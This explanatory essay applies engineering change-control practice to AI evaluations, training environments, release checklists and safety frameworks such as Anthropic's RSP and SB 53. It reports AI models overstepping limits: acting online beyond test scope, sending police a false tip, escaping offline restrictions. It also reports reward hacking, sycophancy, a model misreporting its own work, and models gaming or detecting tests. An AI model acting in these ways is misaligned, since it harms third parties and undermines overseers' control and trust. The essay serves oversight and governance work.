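Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its experiments suggest that the effect can fade. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns in between. Without a reminder it never stopped. The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work,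 so a scope statement at the top of the prompt could be far back in the context by the time it became relevant. The experiment is a harsh test of written scope, though, because the model had already committed itself to a course of action that a limit stated at the start might have prevented.

A scope can also omit the action that causes a problem. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

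Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several less serious cases, including one in which a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. Anthropic has since extended its ban on internet access to all its internal evaluations. A ban is easier to verify than a list of permitted actions, but it makes the tests less like the work that models do for customers.

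Some tests need internet access. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Checking that the network was closed would not have helped in that case. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work out with its partners whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

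### When models help to run the tests

Developers use AI models to grade runs, search transcripts and write code because people cannot read millions of records, but this makes independent verification harder. The July search that missed the fourth incident relied on an AI agent, and the monitor that flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions was itself a Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff could not check every output of the AI graders in its September assessment. It is more confident in comparisons between two conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

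Change control matters more if a model debugs the harness that will test it. The model might remove a real fault, such as a tool that fails to start. It might also loosen a valid check that it misidentifies as a fault, and a tired engineer could approve the change because the scores look more plausible afterwards. A developer can treat each edit as a proposed field change and have a named person who understands the test read and approve the changed lines before the next run.

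The team can then test an older model on both versions of the harness. If the model scores 40% on the old version and 55% on the new one over several hundred runs, the edit has changed what the test measures, and earlier results are no longer comparable. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the edit could affect only the new model, for example if it involves a tool the older one never uses.

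Anthropic's remedies include having the model under test help check its sandbox. This makes sense, because a capable model may find a weakness that people have missed. But if it finds nothing, the sandbox may be sound or the model may not have looked hard enough. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions in the four incidents, so an honest oversight seems a more immediate worry than deliberate concealment. In either case, the team needs a network test that does not depend on the model.

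### The freeze on training environments

Training needs similar controls. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores. Each training environment combines a task with its tools and scoring method, so it contains most of the items in the table for evaluations. A faulty grader produces a wrong score in an evaluation, but in training it can also teach the model to exploit the fault, which researchers call reward hacking.

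In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of this in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had none, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and corrected the environments. It could go back only because it had kept that checkpoint, much as a plant can return to a previous revision of a procedure if it has kept a copy.

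By spring, staff were creating environments faster than reviewers could vet them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. The company tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and, in the process, found other problems in code that had built up over time.

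In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification. Environment owners used the pause to test and repair their environments. The company also replaced its review process and required each repaired environment to be recertified before it could enter another training run.

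During the freeze, staff flagged faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration in more than 10% of the environments in use. They reinstated these environments only after repair. Routine review had let through many faulty environments that a dedicated search could find, though the published figure does not separate serious faults from minor ones.

A developer that freezes every environment delays harmless improvements and urgent repairs. A pump procedure rarely causes such delays, because a plant can isolate one pump while it rewrites OP-114. The freeze does give reviewers a fixed set of environments to examine. If owners had kept editing their environments in April, some approvals would have been out of date within days.

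It is hard to tell how much the freeze achieved, because Anthropic made other changes to its training in the same months. Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents, and it cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known weaknesses. In a simplified simulation of the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment shows that training concentrated on flawed environments can do serious harm, but it does not isolate the effect of the freeze.

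Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring system as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may expect the next warning to be false too, particularly if a training run is waiting. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings and working with environment owners to make them more precise.

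A developer could also require a written reason and a second reviewer for each dismissal, then have someone re-examine a random sample.

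## Controlling an AI release checklist and changes after release

A release checklist brings together the evaluation scores, reviews and approvals used to decide whether a model may go to customers. Developers keep changing the product after release, often by editing its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), and one edit can reach every user almost at once.

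### What a release checklist contains

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT's models that spring. Some checks had more power over a launch than others.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI does not list them as blocking |
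| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model feels to experienced staff who use it | Not by itself |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Yes |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Seldom; staff used them more to track progress |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), for the most advanced models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, other severe harms | OpenAI groups them with the safety evaluations |
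| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users to the new version | It counted in favour of launching |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the document that many developers publish with a new model.

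Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to approve it. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers' models already pose. Risk Reports appear every three to six months. A model released between reports needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than the models covered by the company's published risk analyses.

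The policy has no procedure for waiving a single test. But the officer interprets the policy and the two executives make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate, so in practice they could accept one with a gap. Anthropic also commits to keeping the safeguards described in a Risk Report or reporting noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. This resembles a temporary change at a nuclear plant, except that the full review may come six months later instead of within 14 days.

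### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

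Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. The public prompt did help users find the change, but only after it had gone live. The employee's background also does not explain why one person could alter a public product alone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The company promised three remedies:

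- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for code, so that outsiders could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Only the second remedy would stop a change before it reached users. The other two would shorten how long a bad change stays live.

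xAI did not publish the wording of the change, the name of the person who made it or the way it got past review. VentureBeat quotes Grok blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. xAI's second remedy does suggest that it suspected someone on its staff.

The text on GitHub is also, in effect, an uncontrolled copy, because readers cannot tell whether the live product is using it. A developer can also change a chatbot's behaviour without editing the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training or some other control, but the difference could also have been chance, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the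 next. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls.

The response to the February change did not prevent the one in May. xAI published its prompts after the second incident, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions on the same subject from mainstream academic sources. But in July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had left deprecated code active for about 16 hours. This failure was closer to an operator using Revision 3 of the pump procedure from a locker. It is not evidence that anyone bypassed review again, but round-the-clock monitoring did not catch it quickly. An outsider would need a list of live prompt changes matched with their approvals to judge whether the promised checks on employees work.

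### The GPT-4o update: a full process and a wrong decision

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's normal review, but the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

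OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were studying related problems. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

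The weakness in this case was in the standard, which let the experts give their views but not stop the launch, so a more obedient workforce would have made no difference. The technician supervisor who noticed empty bolt holes at N-Prime was in a similar position.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OP-114 lost its ten-minute wait in much the same way. A test of the combined model could have revealed the problem, but only if it had measured sycophancy.

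OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

Seventeen months later, internal tests did stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that on 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October.

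Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carried a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. However, it was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks unaided and less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since training a model to persist can also make it more likely to exceed its authority.

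The decision is what one would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise to let deception block a launch, but it is weak evidence that the promise was the cause. Two months earlier, the company's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, so a risky release would have been hard to defend under any checklist. Because the press reports give no scores or limits, outsiders also cannot tell whether the model failed a limit set in advance or managers made a judgement after seeing the results.

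Comparing a candidate with the last released model is a useful rule because it doesn't require agreement on what absolute score is safe. However, if a developer tolerates a small drop with each release, the drops could add up to a large one over ten releases. Comparing the candidate with the best earlier model as well would reveal the cumulative drop.

A release checklist also comes too late for some risks, because a model can do harm inside the company long before anyone fills in the checklist. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past restrictions that should have kept it offline and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this was a different model from Astra. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

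### Rewriting the standard: Anthropic's version 3.0

The edits to Grok's prompt were field changes, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, revised the standard itself. Earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Version 3.0 dropped what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them.

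*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new texts. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but some stricter future ones became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic added the Risk Reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund also point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent ones, so the promise to pause had been weaker than many readers thought.

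A change of this size alters the intent of the document, so a shift supervisor could not approve it. Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. Anthropic explained the rewrite in the policy's introduction, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that tests sometimes could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

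An authorised change can still be a bad one. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so no outside body has to approve changes to it, whereas JCO needed government permission to change its licensed process at Tokaimura.

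#### Following a commitment through the versions

Anthropic lists public redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would mark the whole text as changed. A table showing where each old commitment went would be more useful.

Comparing a new version only with the previous one can miss earlier changes, as the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research shows. In version 2.2, a model reached the first level if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 kept only a higher level, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. A reader who compares 3.4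 only with 3.3 sees a technical clarification and misses the removal of the lower threshold in 2.2.

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A reviewer would want a specific written reason for removing a limit just as results approach it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

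Anthropic has also admitted to smaller departures from its first policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In the same round, it replaced tests that the policy named, although the text could be read as requiring a policy update first. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months and removed the ambiguity. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a sensible reason, and announcing a longer interval is better than quietly missing the old one. Still, if every missed requirement is replaced by an easier one, an auditor should compare the current policy with the first version.

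### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the Act's final version on 27 March 2026. Williams and Freund note that in the European Union, the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice adds detail to the relevant parts of the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary.

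| | Regular review | When the framework changes | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | At least once a year | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | At least once a year | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | At least every 12 months, sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Add a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days | For developers that sign |

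The New York terms come from Davis Polk, a law firm, and from Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which gives the 30-day limit. Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

None of the three requires a regulator's approval before the new text applies. A US nuclear plant, by contrast, must get a licence amendment before making a change beyond the limits of section 50.59. A developer in California could weaken its framework, release a model under it the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later, provided that it published the model's transparency report on time. The California section also leaves the developer to judge which modifications are material.

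SB 53 has more force against a company that ignores its own framework. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with that framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This provision could apply if a developer says it tested a model but tested a different checkpoint.

### A new checkpoint 36 hours before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model at 10:00 on Thursday. Its checklist, RC-9, includes the item "Tests complete on the release candidate", which the evaluation lead has signed for checkpoint C-18. At 22:00 on Tuesday, the training lead replaces C-18 with C-19, which was trained for two more days to fix a fault in how the model fills in spreadsheets. The completed tests were therefore run on a model the company no longer plans to release. The release manager changes the item to "Tests complete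 on a recent checkpoint" and leaves the evaluation lead's signature in place.

The edit makes a false statement true without further testing. The item is meant to ensure that the company has tested the model it is about to release, and the new wording no longer does that. It also sets no limit, since "recent" could mean last night or last month. The edit cannot be a field change under the test of intent.

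At 23:00, the evaluation lead sees that the identifier does not match her results, so she withdraws her signature and calls the release manager. They have three options.

The company could **launch C-18** on time because it has already tested it. Customers would have the spreadsheet fault for another week or two, until the company tests C-19 and releases it as an update. This is probably the best choice unless the fault is serious.

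**Rerun the tests on C-19.** The timetable would look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 00:00 | The full set of tests starts |
| Thursday 06:00 | The tests finish after 30 hours |
| Thursday 14:00 | Staff finish reading the results |
| Thursday 16:00 | The safety lead and the chief executive decide |
| Friday 10:00 | Launch, 24 hours late, with a full team at work to watch for problems |

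The rerun costs $80,000 in computing and $9,000 in staff time. The company expects sales of $200,000 on the first day, but most customers will buy a day later instead, so the company counts only a quarter, $50,000, as lost. This brings the total cost to $139,000. If withdrawing a bad model after launch would cost $4 million, the rerun is worth its cost when the chance that it prevents a withdrawal is above 139,000 / 4,000,000, or about 3.5%.

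Nobody knows that chance precisely, and people who want to launch on Thursday will tend to guess low. The calculation also leaves out harm to users, which may be the main reason for the test. It still shows that a one-day delay can cost little compared with a mistake.

**The evaluation lead could run a shorter set of tests.** The company's limit for one type of harmful answer is 2%. She could send C-19 100 test requests overnight. If it gave no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean audit sample. She would need 149 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. A short test can therefore settle some items, but its size has to be based on the limit, not on the hours left. It will also miss any new behaviour that the chosen items do not measure.

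The approvals depend on what the change does:

| Proposed change | Alters the intent? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for this and later launches | Yes | The safety committee, after a full review, as a new revision of RC-9 |
| One exception: launch C-19 after a shorter set of tests | Yes | The safety lead and the chief executive, before launch, with written reasons and a date for the remaining tests |
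| Launch C-18 as tested | No | The release manager, under the existing checklist |
| Correct a broken link to the test plan | No | The release manager and the evaluation lead, within the hour |

The safety lead should not report to the person responsible for the launch date. The exception also needs a plan in case the remaining tests fail, such as returning to C-18 within a day.

The broken link is like the valve with a new number. Someone has moved the test plan, so the address in RC-9 no longer opens it. The two approvers follow the new link and check that it opens the same version of the plan. If the old link opened version 12 and the new one opens version 13, the change is more than an address correction, because version 13 may contain a different limit.

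### Where the comparison with older industries fails

Software developers keep a better record of edits than plants with paper procedures do. Their version control systems store each change to a file with the author, the time and often the reviewer. But a recorded approval doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the change, just as initials on a paper checklist don't prove that someone completed the step. The record also covers only the files in the system. Similarly, Boeing's software could not flag the open door plug because nobody had entered the opening into it.

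Software can also enforce a hold point, which paper cannot. A program can calculate a fingerprint for a model's file, a short code that in practice changes if anything in the file changes. The release system for RC-9 could block the launch of any checkpoint whose fingerprint didn't match the one in the signed test results. It would have blocked C-19 at 22:00 on Tuesday, regardless of what was on the checklist. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to protect its models from theft with controls of this type, including mandatory code review and approval by several people. The same methods could protect a release.

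Someone can still alter the release gate or use an emergency override. A developer needs an override because it may have to replace a harmful model outside working hours. The developer can require two people for each use, alert the safety lead automatically and count the uses each month. The rules for bypassing a gate need as much care as the gate, since someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025.

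A harder difference is that AI evaluations are still research. An engineer can use well-understood physics to explain why the 0.2 bar pressure limit in OP-114 is safe, but a pass mark on an AI test often has no such basis. Anthropic stopped requiring its Board to approve tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer that kept the same evaluation procedure for five years, as a plant might, would soon be running useless tests.

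The practical solution is to control changes to the procedure one release at a time. Researchers can revise the tests freely until they begin evaluating a candidate. After that, any change needs approval until the company decides whether to release the candidate. This keeps the result interpretable and lets researchers improve the tests between releases, but it does not correct flaws in the tests.

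Unlike a pump, an AI model can also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's policy warns that AI models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A developer could then follow every step correctly and still get a misleading result, and document control cannot fix this.

AI developers can sometimes reverse a release. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in about a day, whereas nobody could undo the fall of N-Prime. Releasing first and correcting later is still risky, because users may already have acted on bad advice, and a company that publishes a model's weights for download cannot recall them.

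AI has little accident data, whereas aviation and nuclear power have decades of investigations by bodies that can demand evidence. The best-known AI cases come mostly from the companies' own statements. Users exposed both of xAI's prompt changes because the results were visible, and a subtler edit might have gone unnoticed. Nobody can yet calculate how often developers skip a release check, or how much harm follows when they do.

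#### The objection about bureaucracy

Many engineers will object that this paperwork slows useful work without making it safer, and they have some good evidence. OpenAI followed its process and still released a bad GPT-4o update. Anthropic found that a strict testing schedule lowered the quality of its tests. Boeing's long instruction on removals did not stop staff from opening a door plug without a record. A long checklist can also give managers false confidence, because they see the ticks and assume that somebody has thought about the risks.

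The objection holds for long checklists, and for controls that handle a repaired link the same way as a new pass mark. It is weaker against a short list of checks that can each stop a launch. An automatic comparison of fingerprints takes seconds, and a full rerun in the invented case takes one day. Most of the delay comes from changing the model late, which the team could avoid by setting a deadline for new checkpoints. An engineer who edits a slow rule at night leaves the next team with a weaker check and no explanation. The rule's owner can instead revise it openly, as Anthropic did with its testing interval.

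This reply does not remove competitive pressure. A day's delay hurts a developer more if a rival launches that day, and a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one. Only requirements that bind every developer would change that. So far, California and New York mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks.
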